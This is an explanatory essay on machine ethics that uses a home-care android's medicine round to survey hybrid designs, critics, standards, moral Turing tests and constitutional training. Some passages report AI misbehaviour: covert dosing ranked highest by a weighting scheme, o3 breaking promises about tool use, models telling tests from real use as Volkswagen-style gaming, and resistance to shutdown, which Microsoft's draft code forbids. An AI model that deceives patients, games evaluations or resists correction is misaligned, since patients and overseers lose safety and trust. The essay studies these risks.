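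Song and Yeung also criticise the Andersons' hybrid, in which people list the duties and a machine learns to rank them. They say that nobody knows the parameters behind such a ranking and that it may contain ordinary people's prejudices. The first criticism does not apply to MedEthEx, because its learned principle is a logical rule that anyone can read. The second is more reasonable, though any prejudices in MedEthEx would be those of a few ethicists.

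Yaacov objects that pluralist designs like these still follow one theory at a time. Yaacov gives the example of a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment who fights off essential treatment and endangers people nearby. In Yaacov's view, the best response combines minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance, and only weighing several moral perspectives together leads to it. The woman's case may also need a mixed response. The android could accept today's refusal, ask whether it may tell the nurse about her dizziness, and say nothing to her daughter.

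In Yaacov's own proposal, people supply the machine with theories and principles. The machine would also study cases in which following a theory led to an indefensible result. From the theories, principles and cases, it would form a moral threshold and exclude anything below it. Within that limit, it would learn how much weight each consideration deserves in context, including the priorities of the local culture.

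A small calculation shows why the threshold matters. Let w be the weight on the woman's health and 1 − w the weight on her wishes, and suppose the android scores three actions:

| Action | Health | Wishes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tablet in her tea | +2 | 0 | 2w |
| Call the nurse against her wishes | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
| Let the matter drop | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3w |

Hiding the tablet scores 0 on her wishes because she never finds out and so never complains. This option has the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 1. If the threshold excludes it, the android calls the nurse when w is above 0.5 and takes no further action when w is below 0.5.

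Yaacov also warns that learned weights can fail when the machine's description of the situation is wrong. If the tablets caused the woman's fall, the +2 for health is wrong, and no change to w will correct it. Yaacov therefore proposes that the machine reassess the facts when it has time, and use this slow reasoning to train a faster model for urgent decisions. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested. The fast model could learn to reproduce the slow system's answers without its reasons, which would bring back the main weakness of learning from examples.

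### Rigid rules and opaque learning

Yaacov reports a more general criticism of hybrids such as LIDA, that they have the rigidity of rules and the opacity of learning without a coherent moral framework to compensate.

In LIDA, a strong enough impulse can override a rule, so the complaint about rigidity does not apply. If anything, LIDA's rules are too weak. Dargasz's shield and Yaacov's threshold are deliberately rigid, and most designers would probably accept that rigidity for an act such as secretly medicating a competent patient. Rules that are more likely to need exceptions can stay open to correction.

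Opacity is a more serious problem. Song and Yeung reply that in their design people can trace which principle the machine applied and what numbers went into it, even if they cannot tell how the learned part arrived at those numbers. They think the better estimates justify the remaining opacity. But the estimates can determine the action, as the risk of illness did in the utilitarian calculation for the refused tablet. A network that had learned to give too little weight to old women's complaints could set that risk too low, and the decision would then be biased even though people could read the principle behind it. Dargasz's design has a similar weakness, because an android would need a learned way to recognise from ordinary speech that a patient has fallen or wants something kept private.

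Song and Yeung's division of labour still helps, because engineers can check factual estimates against what happens. If a hundred patients each have an estimated risk of 5 per cent, about five should fall ill. Engineers can't check in this way whether an android gives privacy the right weight. They therefore have a good reason to use learning to estimate the facts and to have people set the weights, or at least review them.

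Wallach and colleagues wanted LIDA to be a practical way to consider as much morally relevant information as possible in the time available, not to embody a single theory. People also act on a mixture of rules, feelings and habits, so the mixture alone is not a strong objection to LIDA's coherence. But designers need to know what they are mixing. Kim and colleagues point out that "values" can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that they can reasonably defend. An android might learn from experience that daughters like to be told about falls, but it should not treat that preference as a principle on a par with the woman's right to confidentiality.

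## Leaving moral decisions to people

All the designs so far leave some moral decisions to people, such as how to score duties or which maxim to choose. Some critics think people should make all the moral decisions, though they would let an android carry tablets and call for help.

### Safe machines in suitable jobs

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that machine ethicists must justify building such agents, and that the reasons they usually give fail. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, though academics could continue to study them.

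A common argument for giving robots moral competence is that they will inevitably need it as they enter hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots are entering these places but reject the conclusion, because a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics, for example. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates from a caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on the estimate, but a human operator decides how to respond.

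A company that gives a robot a moral role has chosen to do so, which defeats the argument that artificial moral agents are inevitable. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend such agents but concede that a toaster only needs to be safe, and that inevitability is no reason to favour something. They support their defence with the example of a driverless car, which may have to brake or swerve before it could consult anyone.

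Preventing harm is a better reason to build artificial moral agents, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ordinary safety engineering can prevent it. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws away from young children. If an artificial moral agent is only a machine that doesn't hurt people, its makers should call it a safe robot, because the word "moral" could lead its owner to believe it cares about her. An android's human face would probably strengthen that belief.

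Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety has to be weighed against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. They give the example of a patient who refuses medicine. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure she always took it, whereas the Andersons' EthEl can take her autonomy into account. They add that a machine needs moral judgement in these cases only if handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Much of the disagreement depends on how often that happens.

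### What the android could leave to a nurse

A car about to crash clearly meets Formosa and Ryan's condition, but a refused blood-pressure tablet usually doesn't, because a few hours' delay rarely matters. The android could offer the tablet, accept the woman's refusal and record it. Before the android started work, a nurse could ask her whom it may call and about what, and it would follow her answer. Formosa and Ryan accuse their opponents of presenting a false choice between safe machines and moral ones, but their own contrast leaves out a third option, a machine that neither forces the tablet on her nor weighs her autonomy against her health.

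The woman's fall is harder to deal with, because she probably didn't have it in mind when she gave her instructions. The android could tell her that it can't judge the matter and offer to put her through to the nurse. If she refuses, it must either report the fall against her wishes or leave her with tablets that may have caused it. Designers could settle this in advance with a rule such as "report every fall", but that rule would be wrong for some patients.

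Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with unpredictable machines by restricting where people use them. The designers of Google's AlphaGo may not know its next move, but this is harmless because the program only plays Go. Robbins later called such restriction "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, keeps the washing inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might hit someone. Formosa and Ryan object that confining driverless cars to special zones would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone.

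A home is also difficult to envelop, since nobody can limit what a lonely woman tells an android, but its makers can limit what it does in response. If it can only record a refusal, offer a call or ring an agreed number, its actions are enveloped even if she can talk to it about anything.

Wallach and Allen's argument applies when such limits are too strict for the job. Allen has said that a chief aim of *Moral Machines* was to start a discussion about whether machines with only a partial capacity for moral decision-making would be better than ethically insensitive ones. In situations that nobody foresaw, an android that can recognise fear is less likely to keep pressing a frightened patient.

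But this assumes that the android will be in those situations, which the critics dispute, and that some sensitivity is better than none. An android that recognised shame but didn't understand confidentiality might ring the daughter to comfort her mother. People may also rely more on a machine that seems sensitive than on one they know to be simple. Only a trial of both machines would show which does less harm.

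The critics' plan also has a practical limit. Suppose an android faces ten moral choices a day with each patient and refers them all to a nurse who has 50 patients. She would get 500 calls a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at two minutes each. If the android called only about refusals, and each patient refused once every ten days, she would get five calls a day. So someone has to decide which choices deserve a call. Designers can do much of this beforehand, but the android needs enough moral sensitivity to recognise when it should ask about a case they missed. Wallach and Allen's argument supports giving androids that sensitivity, which is much less than letting them decide.

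### Trust and better moral reasoning

Some machine ethicists argue that the public will trust robots more if robots have moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what people are supposed to trust. To trust the algorithm, people need to see how it works. A code of conduct would help them trust the designers, and certification would help them trust the development process. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish acceptance from acceptability, since people accept tracking by their phones even though their acceptance doesn't make it acceptable.

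They also say that it is inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and expect people to trust them. The two are consistent, because people trust friends whose actions they can't always predict. Formosa and Ryan explain this by distinguishing trust based on reliability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Giving a machine principles could increase trust based on understanding but reduce trust based on reliability. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, but a weapon that holds back when it detects a child is harder to predict. A care robot might, for moral reasons, deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust does not count for or against artificial moral agents in general, and so concede that it is not a general reason to build them.

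The boldest claim for AMAs is that they could reason about morality better than people. Gips suggested in the 1990s that few human beings live as moral saints "but a robot could". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a machine better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists and whether anybody could know it. If a machine output a moral truth that nobody had recognised before, people would have to take it on faith.

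Formosa and Ryan think they can avoid this dispute. They argue that a driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, whereas a car could have time to consider the moral reasons, which is better than ignoring them. But considering them improves the decision only if the car gives them roughly the right weight, and people disagree about how to weigh a passenger's life against a child's. A more modest comparison, which doesn't depend on an ethical theory, is with a nurse who may snap at a patient at the end of a double shift. Almost everyone agrees that this is worse than answering the patient calmly. An android wouldn't get tired, but a safe robot with no moral reasoning would have the same advantage.

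People who hand moral decisions to machines might also lose their own moral skill. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite Vallor's warning about such "deskilling". Formosa and Ryan accept it as a reason to be careful about how much people hand over, particularly in care work, but not as a reason to avoid building AMAs. That seems right for a machine in a laboratory, but it is less reassuring when a care company replaces most of its night staff with machines.

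### Following rules without understanding them

The android may not be fit to make a moral decision, even if handing it over would be convenient. Sharkey (2017) argues in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* that a robot can follow rules without being able to make moral decisions. People decide what to do in social situations by drawing on a moral understanding of what is appropriate. They notice how others respond, reflect on it and adjust. Sharkey thinks robots are unlikely to manage this in the near future and should not have roles that demand it. One of her examples is a robot carer that, like the home-care android, must decide when to share an older person's private information and when to stop that person doing something risky.

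She argues, in part, that robots lack the biological basis of morality. A robot that loses a wheel feels no pain, so it doesn't care about its own body, let alone anyone else's. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, takes her underlying claim to be that moral agency depends on emotion, which is a separate dispute.

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Sharkey found that the "ethical" robots built by then worked only in narrow settings. Besides the Andersons' and Winfield's robots, she discusses the roboticist Ron Arkin's "ethical governor", a module that blocks a military robot from using force in ways that would break the laws of war or its rules of engagement. Arkin had tested it only in constrained simulations.

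Sharkey also describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a robot to help another robot, which stood in for a human, pick the correct one of two shells. The helper signalled when the "human" was heading for the wrong one. A competitive version got to the correct shell first and kept the "human" away from it, and an aggressive version sent the "human" to the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that it is just as possible to program an unethical robot as an ethical one. The experiment supports Sharkey's point that the programmers made the moral choice in each case.

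Sharkey's survey is now nine years old, and Delphi has since handled hundreds of changes in context, which is some evidence that a machine can generalise beyond one scenario. Her claim that humans can learn from flawed decisions in a way that a robot cannot also looks weaker, because Dargasz's simulated robot added rules when its judge corrected it. The robot did not check whether the judge was right, though, as a person with moral understanding sometimes would.

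A functionalist would reply that only behaviour matters, so an android that responds well in new situations needs no further understanding. *Moral zombies* answers that we might never design algorithms that function exactly as human moral agents do. Neither side can settle this by definition. A nurse who knows why secrets matter will probably cope with a new kind of secret, but a manufacturer has to test whether an android will. Until there are good tests, Sharkey's advice is sensible for decisions that could do serious harm. It is harder to justify for every small judgement a carer makes, such as whether to mention the tablet again after lunch.

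### Responsibility for what the android does

Suppose the android rings the daughter and the woman stops speaking to both of them. Hew would say that the android bears none of the blame. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (Hew, 2015) starts from a mousetrap, which senses and acts without help but deserves neither praise nor blame, because people supplied its rule. For any system S, let S′ be whatever supplied its rules, S″ whatever supplied the rules of S′, and so on:

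S ← S′ ← S″ ← … ← S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾

A system may have several suppliers at each step, and therefore several chains of suppliers. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those humans hold all the responsibility for it.

Learning does not change the result. A trained android alters its responses, but under a fixed learning program that somebody wrote. Its rules still trace back to the engineers who wrote that program and the nurses who marked its answers. The result would change only if the rules traced back in a loop to the machine itself, for example if it rewrote the program that supplies its rules until nothing of the original was left. Hew allowed that this might be possible but thought it beyond foreseeable technology. A company that let one model write the training program for the next would move closer to such a loop,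 though people would still have started the process and chosen to sell the result.

Hew's criterion does not rule out an adult in her right mind, because Hew counts her among the suppliers of her own rules. This assumes what is in dispute, since her ways of learning came from her genes and upbringing, and Hew does not show what she adds to them that a learning machine could not.

The practical conclusion does not depend on that point. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because it would be unjust to blame people for machine behaviour they could not predict. Hew replies that people take on responsibility when they choose to build or use an unpredictable machine. This reply is persuasive when a company knows its android will surprise people and sells it anyway.

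Hew's argument does not count against building artificial moral agents (AMAs) in the sense used since Wallach and Allen, because Hew reserves the term for machines that deserve praise or blame. Hew also explicitly leaves aside whether anyone should build them. According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Beavers distinguishes an agent that does the right thing "however determined" from a responsible moral agent. The home-care android could do the right thing without being a responsible moral agent, and its makers would then be responsible for its decisions, good or bad.

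Hew leaves open how to divide responsibility among those people, which is difficult when hundreds of engineers have worked on the machine. Formosa and Ryan treat this as a problem for law and convention. Regulators could make manufacturers or owners liable, or require insurance, much as dog owners are responsible for animals they can't fully control. Danaher points out that such rules may leave a "retribution gap", because people often want to see a particular person punished. Insurance could compensate the woman for an injury, but it would not identify who should have noticed that the android ignored complaints of dizziness.

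### Microsoft's draft code

A company can also let a machine make some decisions while making sure that people can overrule it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) for public consultation. The 37-page document is intended to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

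Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Microsoft's draft code requires its models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways humans can understand. The models must also treat any violation of the code as a failure, so a model that breaks a rule to finish its task has failed. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion.

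An android built on these lines would not deliver the tablet if doing so meant breaking a rule, and a nurse could stop it in the middle of a round. These limits would help with the persistence that Anthropic found in its own models. But the android would still have to interpret the code in situations its writers had not imagined, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably not be satisfied.

Human control also leaves open whose orders the android should follow. The woman might tell it to stop while her daughter tells it to carry on. A tired carer might order it to crush the tablet into her tea. Matthias raised a similar problem with Arkin's governor, which cannot question its commands, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral one. But an android could accept shutdown without obeying every order. It could refuse to hide the tablet and still let the carer switch it off, which would protect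 the woman from secret dosing by the android while leaving people in final control.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so there is no evidence of how well its models will follow the draft. Since the late version of o3 often broke its promises, Microsoft will have to test whether a model that endorses shutdown actually accepts being shut down.

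## Can good behaviour be specified and tested as a task?

Engineers test a machine by comparing what it does with what it is supposed to do. A good chess computer wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision. Allen and colleagues use these examples to point out that moral behaviour has "no clear task specification". They ask whether a good household robot should rush to help a stranger when this would delay its owner's chores, and whether the owner should be able to change this behaviour in the settings.

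The bottom-up approach is more vulnerable to this problem than the top-down one. A programmer who builds in Kant's test can check whether the program's verdicts follow from it, even if everyone disagrees with them. But a bottom-up designer builds towards a standard, and can't check the machine until somebody states what that standard is. Allen and colleagues accepted in 2005 that different strategies need different criteria for success.

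Defenders of standards can reply that employers, such as hospitals, write specifications for particular jobs rather than for morality in general, and that a home-care android has only one job.

### Specifying the medicine round

Much of the morning medicine round is easy to specify. A care company might require that the android:

- brings the right tablet within 30 minutes of the set time
- gives medicine only openly
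- asks once more after a refusal, then stops until the next dose
- records every refusal as a refusal
- rings only people the patient has agreed to

An inspector could check all of this with a clock and a log. Allen and colleagues call the result "bounded morality". Like operational morality, it covers only what the designers predicted, so it doesn't cover the woman's fall. The company could add a rule such as "respond properly when a patient reveals something new", but then somebody would have to judge what is proper.

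Even a clear requirement can take a lot of testing. Suppose the android may break a confidence in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.001, the company needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means about 3,000 conversations without a breach. A simulator could run these in an afternoon, but the result would hold only if the simulated conversations resembled those in real homes. That would be hard to check, because nobody has a catalogue of what lonely people tell androids.

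### Safety requirements for care robots

The main technical standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. Manufacturers must identify each robot's hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them with protective measures, and then check that the measures work. The listed hazards include batteries, the robot's shape and movement, and people failing to notice the robot. Other clauses deal with stopping, speed, force and stability.

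The standard does not cover ethical issues, according to a consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body. One of the standard's headings, "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", does sound like ethics. An android that gave the woman her neighbour's tablets would clearly have made an incorrect decision. If it rang her daughter, nobody would be physically hurt, and whether the call was incorrect would be a moral question.

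It also does not cover medical applications. An android that fetches a pill could probably count as a mobile servant, but one that decides how strongly to urge a patient to take it might not. The manufacturer may therefore have to settle which rules apply before anyone tests how the android behaves.

ISO confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020. In June 2026, its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition will also cover service robots in shops and other businesses, but it still excludes medical uses.

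Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticised the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee grants that the committee recognises hazards such as unpredictability, but objects that the draft has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise because the robot and the person change each other's behaviour. For example, if the woman learns that every mention of dizziness leads to a phone call, she may stop mentioning it. The android's log would then contain fewer complaints, and the android would look safer even though she was in more danger.

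Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal behaviour or acceptable risk. He thinks a committee must make this choice, openly or not, and he points out that older adults have no systematic representation in the groups drafting the standard. This is a serious gap because engineers can measure how fast an android approaches a woman's bed, but she is a better judge of whether a third reminder is nagging.

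### Hazards that injure nobody

BSI has a separate document for ethics, BS 8611. The current edition (BSI, 2023) replaced *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2016) in March 2023. It treats ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they include psychological and social harm. The method comes from safety engineering. The 2016 edition starts with an ethical risk assessment, then covers protective measures, design recommendations and validation.

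In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) summarise an assessment of this kind for RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet chatbot for conversation. The physical hazards were tripping over the bear and overheating batteries. The psychological hazards were that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared, and that both child and parents might trust it too much. Weak security could let hackers in. The assessors also noticed that the bear kept no record of events, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate, and they recommended adding a recorder.

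A similar assessment of the home-care android would probably list nagging, exposure of secrets and emotional dependence. The designers would have to consider the woman's shame, which Utilibot's designer left out. But a list of hazards does not rank them, so the designers would still have to decide whether the android should tell the nurse about the fall, which reduces the risk of another fall but could humiliate the woman. BS 8611 gives guidance, not requirements, and two companies could follow it carefully and sell androids that do opposite things.

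### Transparency as a requirement

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) wrote a standard on a narrower subject, transparency, and anyone claiming compliance must meet its requirements. *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as IEEE 7001, applies to all autonomous systems, including care robots. IEEE published it in March 2022, and that edition was still current in August 2026.

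Winfield and colleagues helped to write the draft, which their article explains. Transparency means giving people honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form they can understand. The drafters distinguished five groups who need it: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 to 5. They wrote each level as a feature that a system either has or lacks, so that transparency could be tested. For robots, two of the scales are roughly as follows.

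| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | The robot records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation does the same | It also keeps a timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a common format and includes high-level decisions |
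| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators get tools for visualising the log |

The question "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?", one of the article's examples, could come up on the medicine round. Before confiding in her android, the woman could ask it a more delicate question, such as what it would do if a patient told it about a fall. If it answers honestly that it would ring the nurse, she can decide whether to go on. That gives her some control without anyone having to agree on what the android ought to do.

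The weakness is that an android could reach level 4 and still ring the daughter every time, as long as it explained itself. Formal compliance is also easy, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, which a decent manual would achieve. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading. They want companies to state the level for each group and choose the levels through an ethical risk assessment.

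In 2021 Winfield and colleagues described levels 3 and 4 for users as beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can answer both kinds of question fluently, so the difficulty now is whether the answers are honest. A plausible account of why the android rang the nurse may have little to do with what happened inside its network, so inspectors would have to compare its predictions with what it later does. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people overconfident in a system, which seems especially likely with an android that has a sympathetic face and a ready answer.

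### Drafts for humanoid robots

Few standards cover humanoid robots yet. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, an IEEE study group report with several other contributors, explain that most existing standards assume a machine stays upright when its power fails. A two-legged robot can fall on someone nearby, and the humanoids they surveyed weigh 66 kilograms on average. They class support for elderly and disabled people among the highest-stakes uses, partly because people may become emotionally dependent on the robot. They also think a lifelike form encourages people to expect more understanding than the robot has. They recommend new standards for care robots and ways to measure whether the robots' behaviour complies.

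Standards bodies have started with factories. ISO 25785-1, a proposed standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that a review of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had found none published. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not the standards are published by then.

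China has moved faster. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A draft government plan described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028. Some would cover ethical requirements and social impact, but these are harder to write and don't exist yet.

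Two other projects apply more directly to an android at the woman's bedside. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* calls for common terms and technical specifications for distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gesture, voice and timing. These details matter because an android that leans over a patient and repeats its question after two seconds is putting pressure on her, whatever words it uses. A specification could set a minimum distance and a minimum wait. In April 2026, ISO also began a working draft on the quality, security and privacy of datasets for humanoids, which would matter to a company that trains its androids on nurses' marks and recordings of patients saying no.

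Researchers have the same priorities as the committees. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from the previous five years and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on social and ethical questions. This is understandable, since tact has no unit of measurement as force does. As a result, a manufacturer can certify nearly everything about the medicine round except the part that raises a moral problem.

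### The moral Turing test

Where nobody can write a specification, a tester can compare the machine with people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether a judge, conversing by text, could tell a computer from a person. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test in their 2000 article. The conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. Testers can run it without first settling which ethical theory is true.

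The three saw that this rewards a machine for talking well. A Kantian might not mind, since Kant cared about an agent's reasons, but a follower of Mill would care more about what the machine does. So they described a version in which the judge reads paired descriptions of real, morally significant acts, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with every clue to identity removed. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance.

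Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs of responses to refused medicine, half from nurses and half from androids, and tries to tell which came from androids. A judge who guessed would get about 50 right, and would get 59 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time, so the android could be said to fail if the judge gets at least 59 right. With 10,000 pairs, it would fail at 5,083. The same android could therefore pass a short test and fail a long one.

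A worse problem is that the test favours human-like behaviour, even when it is bad. Tired nurses sometimes snap at people. An android that never did might be identified by its patience and fail, while one that snapped as often as humans do would pass. Allen and colleagues concede that being indistinguishable from humans may be too low a standard.

Allen, Varner and Zinser responded with the comparative moral Turing test, in which judges decide which of two agents, a human and a machine, acted less morally, rather than which is the machine. The machine passes if judges do not pick it as the worse one more often than the human, so a patient android does well on this test.

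An overall score can still hide serious failures. If judges prefer the android in 95 pairs out of 100, it passes, even if it drugged the patient's tea in the other five. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not come out worse in any pair. That rule would fail the android for drugging the tea, unless the nurses in all five pairs had done something just as bad. The result also depends on which humans take part, because outperforming an exhausted temporary worker is much easier than matching the best nurse on the ward.

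### Experiments with language models

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran an early modified version of the test with OpenAI's GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 US adults read moral evaluations written by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written some of the passages, they correctly identified which ones significantly more often than chance.

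GPT-4 passed something like the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its perceived superiority may have revealed that it was a machine, though they allow for other explanations. If they are right, the objection that the original test sets too low a standard has some experimental support.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared AI with a more expert human in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). In their first study, 501 Americans preferred an older GPT model's moral justifications to those of ordinary Americans. The second study used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Its 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

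Both models are now well out of date, and current ones probably write better advice. But the word "perceived" in the second title matters, because the raters were members of the public, who may mark a columnist down for saying something unwelcome. Training on human approval strongly pushes a model to avoid displeasing people in this way. The studies are therefore good evidence that people will accept moral advice from a machine, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right.

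### Good answers and good conduct

What GPT-4 wrote had no effect on anyone. An android could give excellent advice about keeping an old woman's secrets and then ring her daughter and reveal them. The late version of o3 often promised not to use a tool and then used it. Question-and-answer benchmarks, such as the ASIMOV benchmark for robots, have the same limit when they grade a model's verdict on an action without observing the action.

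The action-based moral Turing test was supposed to avoid this, and testers could run it properly. Medical schools already examine students with actors who play patients. An actor in a furnished flat could refuse a pill, mention a fall, ask for secrecy, and see what the android does over the following week. This would be slower and more expensive than a questionnaire, but it would test how the android behaves.

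Testing good behaviour as a task would work only if the android behaved the same way when it was not being tested. The standard warning is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a trained network might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This ability is harmless in itself but becomes dangerous in a model whose behaviour depends on what it predicts its grader wants. A furnished flat full of cameras would give such a model many clues that it was being tested.

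Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that any test based on imitation is open to deception and poor reasoning. They prefer verification, in which designers build a system whose reasoning people can inspect and use to predict what it will do. Verification suits MedEthEx, which can cite its clauses, but is much harder for a trained network. A bottom-up designer who accepts their argument may therefore have to give up some flexibility or keep relying on behavioural tests.

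The company can also keep checking after the android goes on sale. Suppose 1,000 androids each make ten moral choices a day and break a confidence once in 1,000 choices. That is ten breaches a day. Inspectors who read a random 1 per cent of the logs would find a breach about once every ten days. They would be checking real conduct, with no staged flat for a model to recognise. However, each breach they found would already have hurt someone.

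To judge these cases, the inspectors would need the logs that IEEE 7001 describes at level 4 for accident investigators, which include the reasons for decisions. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy. For the morning the android kept the woman's secret, the log would contain an entry like "did not ring daughter, because patient fell and is ashamed of it", which a stranger at the company might read.

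## Do written principles or examples carry over better to new situations?

Inspectors can stage only the situations they think of, and the woman's fall was not one of them. To handle it, the android has to generalize from either a written principle about secrets or a few thousand examples of nurses keeping them.

For most of the history of machine ethics, designers could hardly compare written principles with examples, because a principle had to become code before a machine could use it. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists objected to building in Asimov's laws because the laws are in English, so "how the heck do you program that?"

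Robots can now run on models that take instructions in English. A care company can type "do not reveal what a patient tells you in confidence" into the prompt, the text a model is given before it responds, without defining "confidence" in code, because the model has learned a meaning for the word in training. One model may have learned that telling a nurse breaks a confidence, and another that a nurse is entitled to know. Both would be following the rule as they interpret it. So a written principle never carries over entirely by itself, because the model interprets it using examples from its training.

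### A robot that takes instructions in words

A current example is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and words into movements. Its test tasks included serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in order with a 96 per cent success rate. Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts.

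In the factory, Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. In a home-care android built this way, the planning model would probably apply the rule about confidences. The rule would then protect the woman only if the planning model detected what was happening in the room and the movement model carried out its instructions.

### Principles in the prompt and principles in training

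A constitution is a written set of principles used to train or instruct a model. The simpler way to use one is to put it in the prompt. The model then reads the whole document each time it makes a decision, and the company can change a rule in an afternoon.

Constitutional training uses the document earlier, while the developer is still adjusting the model. A typical version runs as follows.

1. The developer writes the constitution.
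2. The model drafts an answer to a difficult request, such as a patient's plea to keep a fall secret.
3. The model receives its own draft together with a relevant principle, criticises the draft and rewrites it.
4. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to give similar ones straight away.
5. The model then writes pairs of answers to new requests. A model compares each pair with the constitution and picks the better answer.
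6. A separate network learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards answers with high scores.

In step 6, the usual formula for the chance that answer A beats answer B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If asking "may I tell your nurse?" scores 2 points more than ringing the daughter, it should win about 88 per cent of comparisons between the two. Sermanet and colleagues point out that people need only write the constitution, because the model supplies the comparisons. Delphi, by contrast, learned from 1.7 million human judgements.

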